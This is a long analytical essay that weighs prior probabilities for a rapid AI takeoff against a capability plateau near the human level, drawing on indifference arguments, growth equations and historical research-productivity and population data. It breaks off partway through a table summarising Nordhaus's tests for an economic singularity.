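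The equal-weight argument can make the lottery player's mistake, since it considers takeoff and plateau because both are easy to describe. Yudkowsky instead applies indifference to a logarithmic scale of time, running from the Planck time, the shortest interval with a clear meaning in physics, to the age of the universe. Nothing on this scale marks out the timescale on which people live. Yudkowsky therefore argues that an AI that takes off at all is likely to need either fewer than 10^15 consecutive processor operations or more than 10^19, because the range between them covers only a small part of the scale. At two billion operations a second, these limits come to about 6 days and 158 years. Yudkowsky rounds them to "less than a week or more than a century" and calls this a "pretty naive version" of the argument.

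The conclusion depends on where the scale begins and ends. The table spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of time on three different scales.

| Start and end of the scale | Under 6 days | 6 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| One processor operation to the age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| One day to 1,000 years | 14% | 72% | 14% |

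On the first scale, the middle range is as unlikely as Yudkowsky suggests. But that scale also gives a 56% probability to a takeoff that finishes in less time than a single processor operation, which is impossible. The third scale leaves out takeoffs of under a day, which is reasonable if improving an AI involves training runs that last weeks or months. On that scale, the middle range is by far the most likely.

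A logarithmic scale suits time better than it suits the returns ratio, because the unit of time is arbitrary. But setting the two ends of the scale requires knowledge of how people and machines do AI research, which the argument from units can't provide. The lottery is different because its organisers built the machine to make every combination equally likely. Astronomers can estimate the odds of an Apophis impact because they have measured the asteroid's orbit.

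Even with a well-chosen scale, the antiprediction only divides the probability of takeoff between fast and slow versions. It does not change the probability of a plateau. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with a century-long takeoff would lose to a faster one, so only the fastest attempt matters. This argument supports a fast takeoff most strongly if the attempts are independent. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of at least one fast takeoff. If all ten face the same obstacle, such as the time experiments take, the chance could be as low as 20%.

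### Would stopping near the human level be a coincidence?

A capability plateau requires a ceiling near the human level, which some writers find suspicious. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky asks why the easy improvements should run out at or before the human level rather than far beyond it.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski makes the same point from the history of language models in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion with a sceptic named Tsvi. Demski roughly grades GPT-1's writing in 2018 at the level of an elementary-school pupil, GPT-4's in 2023 at that of an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus's in 2024 at that of a graduate student. Demski argues that it would be "an odd coincidence" if this progress stopped right around the human level.

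Without further support, this argument again relies on the principle of indifference, now applied to the level of the ceiling. Suppose AI capability has 20 possible steps, people are at step 10, and the ceiling is equally likely to be at any step. Once an AI has reached step 10, its ceiling must be somewhere from 10 to 20. If "not far above the human level" means step 10 or 11, the probability of a plateau is 2 in 11, or 18%. That figure depends entirely on how the steps are defined, and AI capability has no agreed unit for defining them.

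Tsvi replied that the human level might be special after all, because AI systems learn mostly from data that people produced, so their progress could easily stop within the human range. Demski accepted that this invalidates the argument as first stated. If someone who uses the 20 steps is 40% confident that human data limits AI to the human level, their probability of a plateau rises from 18% to 51%, close to the even odds that ignorance was supposed to justify. Nearly all of the increase comes from a belief about training data, which evidence can support or undermine.

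Demski still expects progress beyond that ceiling because developers have changed how they train models. A model trained only to imitate human text can at best match what people can write in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises the limit to people's ability to tell better answers from worse ones. A third method gives models problems whose answers a computer can check and trains them on the reasoning that led to correct answers. People usually set these problems but don't have to be able to solve them. However, this method directly improves performance only on checkable tasks, so gains elsewhere depend on the model applying what it has learned to other kinds of work.

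Games show what can happen without the data limit. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki page that collects versions of the keyhole argument, includes a comment by Yudkowsky on the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky called human-level skill a "small and undistinguished region" and joked that programs had been level with the best players for about a week that January. But a Go program can play itself as often as its developers like, and the rules determine who won. Tsvi had already made an exception for this kind of data. Go is therefore good evidence about fields with automatic scoring, but weaker evidence about AI research, where the choice of a promising experiment can't be scored this way.

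Other writers argue for a ceiling without placing it near the human level. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* compares AI to smartphones, whose sales grew explosively from 2010 until the market was saturated around 2015, and concludes that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor. *Why AI may not foom* points out that a program 25% as efficient as the best possible one can double its efficiency only twice. By the same arithmetic, a program that is 0.1% as efficient could double its efficiency almost ten times, and the post also notes that no general method can find the most efficient program for a problem. Yudkowsky accepts that physics imposes limits but expects them to be far above human brains. A takeoff could still happen below a high ceiling, so these arguments support a plateau only if there is reason to think that little room for improvement is left.

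### Chalmers's argument and the pace of each generation

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states Good's idea of an intelligence explosion more carefully in *The Singularity*. Chalmers argues that people will build AI of human-level intelligence, that this AI will lead to AI more intelligent than people, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step relies on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it can design a successor that is at least 10% more intelligent again.

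Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from people who designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been used up, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. Both objections are convincing, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

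Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case intelligence would level off only about 21% above where it started. If every generation instead gains 10%, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. A small difference in returns therefore separates a nearby plateau from unlimited growth, and reasoning about the concept of intelligence can't show which to expect.

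The proportionality thesis also doesn't determine how fast AI improves. The 73 generations would take six years if each lasted a month, and 146 years if each lasted two years. Chalmers allows years or decades for each of the later steps, and centuries for the whole argument. The conclusion also holds only if no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle prevents AI systems from using their abilities. Chalmers's argument is therefore a better case against a lasting plateau than for a takeoff that compresses years of progress into months.

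### Who carries the burden of proof?

Thorstad thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion must prove their case because they claim so much. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is often too slow for this. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

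Thorstad warns that such curves often flatten. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives five reasons for scepticism, including that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that good ideas get harder to find. Another is bottlenecks. Even if nine tenths of a program's running time were eliminated, the program would run only ten times as fast. A fourth reason is physical. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them creates heat that is hard to remove.

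The fifth is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites chess and Go programs, whose ratings rose linearly while the computing power they used grew exponentially. Those ratings are logarithmic, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

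The last four reasons concern how AI research works, and each could be strong or weak depending on the measurements. They also count more against an intelligence explosion, which is Thorstad's target, than against rapid takeoff as defined here. A bottleneck that limits AI research to a tenfold speed-up would prevent an intelligence explosion but still allow a rapid takeoff. Ruling out rapid takeoff would require a tighter bottleneck. For example, if AI could speed up only half the work, research could never go more than twice as fast. Thorstad also accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

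Only the first reason bears directly on the prior. Thorstad explains in a footnote that calling a claim extraordinary means saying it has a low prior probability. The slogan about extraordinary evidence therefore can't establish that the prior is low, because it already assumes so. In a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) recommended "very low credence" in the singularity hypothesis until its advocates meet their burden, and the published version recommends "low credence". Neither version gives a number.

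A burden of proof is mainly a rule about who must produce evidence and what happens if they don't. A jury should acquit a defendant whom it considers 70% likely to be guilty, and the acquittal doesn't lower that probability. A claim can deserve a low prior because it requires several separate things to be true. The singularity hypothesis requires growth to accelerate, to keep accelerating and to continue until machines are far beyond people. If someone gave each requirement a probability of 70%, assuming the earlier ones were met, the probability of all three would be 34%. That is well below one half but far above the working paper's very low credence. A lower result would require lower probabilities for the individual steps, and those would need their own justification.

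The same test applies to a capability plateau, which requires that AI levels off, that it does so close to the human level, and that no new method, chip or source of data gets past the obstacle for a long time. If each requirement is given a probability of 70%, multiplying them also gives 34%. Thorstad's reasons only partly support the first requirement, because growth can keep slowing without stopping, and they offer little support for the second. Something can level off far above where it started, as world population should after growing almost sevenfold from its 1900 level.

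Putting a burden of proof on both sides doesn't lead to a fifty-fifty split. If neither side can meet its burden, more of the probability belongs to trajectories that are neither a takeoff nor a plateau. Chalmers and Thorstad could both be right if AI becomes far more intelligent than people over a century or two but never improves fast enough to compress years of progress into months. The takeoff and plateau hypotheses would then both be false.

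## What growth models say about acceleration and ceilings

Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about how much each improvement in AI would help to produce the next. Growth models turn that disagreement into a question about a few numbers. Most recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

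A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of research work that a given stock of chips can do. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each of them is. The two exponents describe why research runs into diminishing returns:

- λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast.
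- β is above 0 and accounts for the easy ideas running out, which economists call fishing out. If β is 1, the percentage growth that a fixed team can achieve halves each time A doubles.

### Deriving the condition for acceleration

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which A rises each year:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. Growth stays steady only if the workforce expands fast enough for L^λ to grow as fast as A^β. A then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research input, so λ/β is the returns ratio, r. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, for example, ten doublings of research input bring eight doublings of efficiency.

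Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. The number of AI researchers then rises in proportion to software efficiency, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side, so the growth rate rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. It stays constant if r = 1 and falls if r < 1. Ord derives the same threshold but uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β.

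The next table shows three cases with λ = 0.8. In each, the first doubling of A takes one year.

| β | r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 9 months | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 0.8 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 0.8 | 14 months | 20 years | 101 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before, so the curve would go through infinitely many doublings in about 4.1 years. The middle row shows the balance that Yudkowsky called the soft-takeoff keyhole.

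### Why r = 1 does not divide takeoff from plateau

In the bottom row, A rises roughly as the fifth power of time, so it does not plateau. If A starts at 1, it equals (1 + 0.149t)^5 after t years, which eventually passes every level. Its percentage growth rate falls, but A still rises by more each year than it did the year before. As Ord notes, diminishing returns alone can never stop A from growing in models of this kind, whatever the value of β.

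An r below 1 doesn't rule out a rapid takeoff either. Suppose r stays at 0.8, and software efficiency doubled every year before automation because developers kept hiring. AI then takes over the research, and developers can run enough copies to immediately make the workforce 50 times as large. With λ = 0.8, progress becomes 23 times as fast. The first ten doublings, which would have taken a decade at the old rate, take 11 months. The next ten take nearly four years, and the ten after that take fifteen, which is slower than before automation. The takeoff is rapid, but it ends in slow growth without any plateau.

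The difference here comes from the size of the initial jump, which r doesn't measure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates the two in a similar model. More computing power or more researchers can speed up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another, so fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

### Two assumptions behind the simple model

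The derivation treats AI researchers as the only input, but research also needs experiments, which use computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes both inputs in its simulation, holding the computing power for experiments constant while AI labour grows in proportion to the level of software. How much this limit on computing power slows software progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

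*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out the consequences. If labour can readily replace experiments, the condition remains λ > β. In an intermediate case, where each input accounts for a fixed share of research effort, λ must first be multiplied by labour's share. With λ = 0.8, β = 0.4 and a labour share of 40%, the result is 0.32, which is less than β, so growth slows even though r is 2. If labour is a poor replacement for experiments, a fixed supply of computing power limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth then explodes only if earlier discoveries make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans could also have produced an explosion.

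The derivation also assumes that any number of researchers can work at once, with λ the same for a thousand as for a billion. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes by bringing in more engineers, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of this work happen in parallel, but developing them is itself research.

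Trammell therefore limits research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. If that technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, although an r below 1 still rules one out.

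Both corrections make sustained acceleration harder. Neither creates a ceiling, so they move probability away from takeoff without giving it to a plateau.

### Where a ceiling comes from

A model has a ceiling only if its author puts one in. The simplest way, which Ord describes, is to take the equation for exponential growth and subtract a term that is tiny at first:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. A grows at 99% of the unhindered rate when it is 1% of K, at 50% when it is half of K, and stops growing when it reaches K. This produces the S-shaped curve that people who expect a plateau have in mind. K is a separate parameter that can't be calculated from λ, β or r, and when A is at 1% of the ceiling, the slowdown is far too small to detect in noisy data on AI progress.

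A ceiling ends acceleration even where the feedback is strong. In Burtsev's model, each improvement boosts later research but also makes it harder, and improvements amplify one another while the ratio of the boost to the added difficulty is above 1. In a version with a finite frontier, the added difficulty grows without limit as capability approaches the frontier. If the boost stays constant and the ratio starts at 2.5, Burtsev's illustrative difficulty curve brings the ratio down to 1 at 60% of the way to the frontier. Progress continues beyond that point but slows down. Burtsev adds that a major scientific advance could move the frontier, so it may only be the limit of one approach to AI.

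Some of the possible ceilings that Ord lists would support a capability plateau much better than others. The limits of reasoning itself and the energy available from one star are far off, and nothing obvious ties the best possible silicon chip or neural network to the human level. A high credence in a plateau therefore has to rest mostly on gaps in the training data, flaws in the AI that starts the process, or a particular reason to think that neural networks stop improving near the human level.

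Some parts of AI software have low ceilings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, which can at most double in efficiency if they are already at 50% of the maximum. Progress can also stall when AI speeds up only one part of a process, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI hasn't sped up hold it back.

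A plateau concerns how capable AI is, whereas A in the derivation measures how efficiently AI of a given capability runs. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because the model produces ever more copies of a researcher whose ability never improves. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that efficiency could accelerate while capability does not, for instance if capability had hit a hard ceiling. Taken literally, then, the standard model of a software intelligence explosion is compatible with a capability plateau. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because a vast AI workforce could also work on making AI more intelligent.

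### Fast growth that never reaches infinity

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this results from assuming that the speed of progress depends on A raised to a fixed power, and asks what happens if the speed can be any function of A, f(A).

Growth is faster than exponential in the long run if the growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. For A to reach infinity in a finite time, the integral of 1/f(A), which adds up the time needed for each small gain, must also be finite.

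The function A log A meets the first requirement but not the second. Its growth rate is proportional to log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. The hundredth doubling therefore takes about half as long as the fiftieth, and the two-hundredth about half as long as the hundredth. The doubling times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum has no limit, so A grows ever faster without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord suggests that this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. But only a narrow range of functions behaves this way, and any duplication or fishing out could push growth outside it.

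The range becomes much wider once a model includes the time each trip around the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Differential equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone is 30 metres from its speaker, the howl gets louder about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI research, a step can take months or years.

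If every step takes at least some minimum time, A can't reach infinity by any date, however large the steps are, because only finitely many fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that reaching infinity in finite time requires both that the steps shorten quickly enough for their durations to have a finite sum and that the improvements add up to more than any fixed level. If the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, A never becomes infinite, because the durations have no finite sum. If the nth step instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, A reaches infinity after about 101 years.

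In an early example from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and need one year for the second, half a year for the third, and so on. All the doublings finish within four years. Ord objects that each new generation of chips takes some minimum time to manufacture.

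Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, and improvements to them soon run out. Better training methods take months to improve results, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Burtsev reaches a related result in a continuous model with a delay, where adding researchers and chips can speed up an amplifying loop only to a limit set by the length of the development cycle. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey, points out that a bigger improvement in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

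A numerical example shows how Ord's phases follow from a minimum generation time. Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many generations would finish within five years. If no generation can take less than a month, the first twelve take 56 months and multiply A by about 4,000, with growth speeding up throughout. The next twelve take a month each, or a year in total. Growth is then exponential, at twelve times the initial rate, until A nears whatever ceiling exists.

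This changes the keyhole argument. In the standard model, steady exponential growth under full automation requires r to be exactly 1. With a minimum generation time, growth is steady whenever each generation improves A by the same proportion, which Ord considers quite plausible. That is a substantial assumption, because the proportional improvements would shrink if ideas got harder to find faster than the AI workforce could compensate. Even so, "flatline or blow up" leaves out a third outcome, steady growth at a much faster pace, which counts as a rapid takeoff if the pace is twelve times the old one.

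### How the choice of scale changes the picture

Whether progress looks like takeoff or levelling off can also depend on the scale, as Ord points out. Suppose an AI system scores t^10 on some measure after t years. Its scores after one, two and three years are 1, 1,024 and 59,049, so its second yearly gain is 57 times as large as its first. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same scores are 0, 10 and 15.8, and the second gain is only about 58% of the first.

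Some conclusions stay the same when the measurement scale changes. If a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues identify another example, the strength of the feedback loop. In their version, efficiency raises capability and capability raises research effort. The loop's strength is the product of two elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Squaring the capability score doubles the response of capability to efficiency and halves the response of research to capability, so the product stays the same.

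Other changes of scale matter more. An AI that gets 99% of tasks right fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in 1,000. As accuracy approaches 100%, the average time between failures goes to infinity. The same progress would look like an explosion on a graph of time between failures and like a curve flattening at its maximum on a graph of accuracy. Ord warns that the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR, could explode in this way. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. It could become infinite when a system is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, even if the system remained worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas.

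Both hypotheses can therefore seem true of the same period. Efficiency and performance on checkable tasks might rise rapidly while broader abilities stay near the human level. Measuring in years of progress doesn't solve this problem, because people still have to choose which abilities to count.

### What measurements over a short period can settle

Whether capability reaches infinity depends on f(A) at every level of A, including levels far above any that AI has reached. Strong returns later can outweigh weak returns earlier, and vice versa. This is why Ord thinks local measurements alone can't settle whether an explosion is under way. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard model, rising growth rates mean that capability will reach infinity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow very fast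 and still be finite on every date.

Near the boundary, tiny changes in the exponent also produce very different outcomes. If the speed of progress is proportional to A^0.999, A grows as the thousandth power of time, but if it is proportional to A^1.001, A reaches infinity in finite time. No measurement of AI progress could tell these exponents apart. Acceleration can also be hard to see at first because, as Burtsev points out, a loop that has only just become self-amplifying grows slowly.

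These limits matter less for rapid takeoff, because a takeoff doesn't have to reach infinity or even accelerate for long. In the example with r = 0.8, ten doublings were enough, and the two exponents just mentioned give almost identical histories over that range. Forecasting a takeoff therefore depends on returns over the next few orders of magnitude, and present measurements are a better guide to those returns than to the long-run behaviour of f. Measurements help less with forecasting a plateau, because a system far below its ceiling grows almost as if the ceiling weren't there.

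### Research sectors that feed one another

The standard model has a single loop, in which software improves software while the chips stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, where progress in one can speed up progress in others. Better AI software can help design better chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

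The exact condition uses a table of elasticities, with one row and one column for each input that accumulates. Each entry gives the percentage by which progress in the row's input speeds up when the column's input rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a summary number for the whole table, is above 1. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up progress in that sector by 0.8% and in the other by 0.3%. Growth in either sector alone would slow down, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and growth accelerates. Burtsev finds the same effect among AI developers that learn from one another, where the industry as a whole can be self-amplifying although no single developer is.

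Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If software research is fully automated and just 5% of research in other sectors is automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Ord's objection about generation times applies to the infinite endpoint, and it is especially strong here because chip factories take years to build. The condition for acceleration is more robust. Under it, an r below 1 for software alone would not rule out explosive growth across the economy, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

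### What the models can contribute to a prior

Models improve a prior by breaking a vague question into parts. A credence in rapid takeoff depends on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, on r, on how much experiments and coordination slow research down, and on how short a generation can get. A credence in a plateau depends mainly on how high the ceiling is and how long it lasts.

The parameter values have to come from outside the growth models. Burtsev presents the model's scenarios as conditional demonstrations and "not probabilistic forecasts". Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the level of technology has no natural units, so we can estimate ratios such as r from data, but not β by itself. Some quantities have hardly been measured. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI developers spend on running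 AI for their own research, and Trammell writes that almost no one has studied how fast the technology for parallel research improves.

Even without parameter values, the growth models can be used to work out what equal weight implies. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that research will speed up enough for a rapid takeoff if no ceiling gets in the way, and an independent 20% chance of a lasting ceiling near the human level. The forecaster also thinks that half of such ceilings would stop progress before it amounted to a takeoff. The probability of a takeoff is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.1), or 54%, and the probability of a plateau is 20%. To make the two equal without changing the other judgements, the forecaster would have to raise the probability of such a ceiling to 46%. That would be a specific claim about training data, neural networks and other possible limits, and nothing in the growth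 equations supports it.

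## Research returns and growth outside AI

A forecaster can estimate the returns ratio and the ceiling from the history of other research and of economic growth before measuring AI itself.

### What falling research productivity means for r

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing a field's annual growth rate by its effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Research productivity fell in nearly every field they studied.

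Computer chips are the best-known case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Across the US economy, it has fallen by about 5.1% a year since the 1930s. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while the productivity of research on them fell by about 5% a year. In medicine, the number of new drugs per researcher fell by about 3.5% a year, to about a fifth of its earlier level after 45 years.

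These declines look similar, but they correspond to very different returns ratios. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), Jones's equation makes the growth that each researcher delivers proportional to A^(−β). Research productivity then falls β times as fast as A rises. Since r equals 1/β in this case,

r = yearly growth of the technology ÷ yearly fall in research productivity

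| Field | Growth per year | Fall in research productivity per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.32 |
| Crop yields | 1.3% | 5% | 0.26 |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also puts the ratio for the economy at 0.32, and its own replication gave 0.25. New drugs have no comparable ratio, because a count of approvals isn't a level of technology that grows by some percentage each year.

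Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet r is about 16 times as high for chips. We can learn little from the fall without comparing it with the progress made over the same period.

The value of r for chips also depends on measuring progress by transistor count. If a chip must hold 32 times as many transistors to be twice as useful for research, five doublings of transistor count produce one doubling of usefulness, and r drops to about 1. Thorstad makes a version of this point when he objects that computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent.

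Economists and other writers disagree about how far to trust these measurements. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* adds complementary evidence from other papers. *Physical limits and diminishing returns of innovation* finds a decline plausible but calls the attempt to quantify it crude. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, 0.32 understates the returns to research itself, and the difficulty of selling ideas would matter less to an AI developer that uses its own discoveries.

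### Why harder ideas alone don't produce a plateau

If r is 0.32 and the number of researchers stays constant, doubling the level of technology requires raising cumulative research almost ninefold. Each doubling therefore takes far longer than the one before, though progress never stops. If the number of researchers grows fast enough, progress doesn't slow, as happened with chips.

When AI does the research, the research workforce grows as the technology improves. In the earlier example, automation immediately made that workforce 50 times as large. If r is 0.32 instead of 0.8, and no work is duplicated, the first two doublings take three months in total and the third takes ten months. The fourth ends nearly five years after automation, so total progress is by then behind what the old pace of one doubling a year would have produced. The fifth takes more than sixteen years.

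In the equations, this is a short burst followed by endless slowing, but people living through it might reasonably call it a plateau. Low returns can therefore support something close to the plateau hypothesis if capability stalls along with efficiency. The value of 5.1 for chips would instead produce acceleration, with each doubling taking only 57% as long as the last, if each one also doubled the research workforce. Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas get harder to find is compatible with both slowing and acceleration.

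### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Over the long run, growth has sped up enormously despite diminishing returns. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this by assuming that more people produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once, and that better technology allows the land to support more people. The model predicts that for most of history, the population's percentage growth rate was proportional to its size. Kremer found support for this in the population record. He also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

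DeLong (1998) gives population estimates from which we can calculate the growth rates.

| Period | World population at start and end | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million to 50 million | 0.03% | 2,500 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million to 170 million | 0.12% | 570 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million to 265 million | 0.04% | 1,560 years |
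| 1000–1500 | 265 million to 425 million | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million to 720 million | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 0.51% | 140 years |
| 1850–1950 | 1.2 billion to 2.5 billion | 0.73% | 94 years |
| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion to 6 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

The acceleration is clear but uneven. Growth in the first millennium AD was only about a third as fast as in the millennium before. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied total world output over a similar span. Exponential growth fits that record badly, because the doubling time kept shrinking. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's fitted model gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

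Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Productivity growth in developed countries has slowed from about 2.9% a year in 1970 to about 1.2%. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. Growth therefore appears to accelerate in data that start in 10,000 BC but to slow in data that start in 1960.

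The two records are consistent because the feedback loop between output and population broke. For most of history, extra output fed extra children, some of whom had ideas that raised output again. During the demographic transition, people became rich enough that they stopped turning higher income into larger families. Research then depended on a workforce that no longer grew in step with technology.

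Growth could accelerate even with an r as low as 0.32. Suppose that doubling the number of farmers on the same land raises the harvest by 68%. A doubling of technology can then support four doublings of population before food per person falls back to its old level. If research input grows with population, those four doublings yield 4 × 0.32, or 1.28, further doublings of technology. Each doubling of technology therefore leads to more than one further doubling, and growth speeds up.

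AI systems that do research could restore the feedback loop, because developers can turn better software and higher revenue directly into more of them. This is the best historical argument for a takeoff, and Davidson's report on explosive growth explores it in detail. But a commenter on Roodman's article notes that Kremer's pattern held until perhaps a couple of centuries ago and then failed, and calls this "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything". Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, stresses that the range of possible futures is wide and includes implosion.

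The long-run record also contains nothing as abrupt as a rapid takeoff. Population growth took more than two centuries to rise roughly ninefold, from its rate between 1500 and 1750 to its rate in the second half of the twentieth century. Part of the reason is that raising and training a new researcher takes about twenty years, whereas a developer can copy an AI system almost immediately. The record is therefore better evidence that such loops can accelerate than of how quickly they do so.

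### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that computing was already pushing the economy towards a singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year. Whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can replace labour and other inputs. If it can replace them easily, computers and software make up an ever larger share of production, and the whole economy starts to grow at their pace. If it can't, the inputs that improve slowly limit overall growth.

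In one simulation, information technology improves by 10% a year and replaces labour fairly easily, and growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Nordhaus then checked seven predictions against American data.

| Expected before a singularity | What the data showed | Result |
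|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift the other way | Negative |
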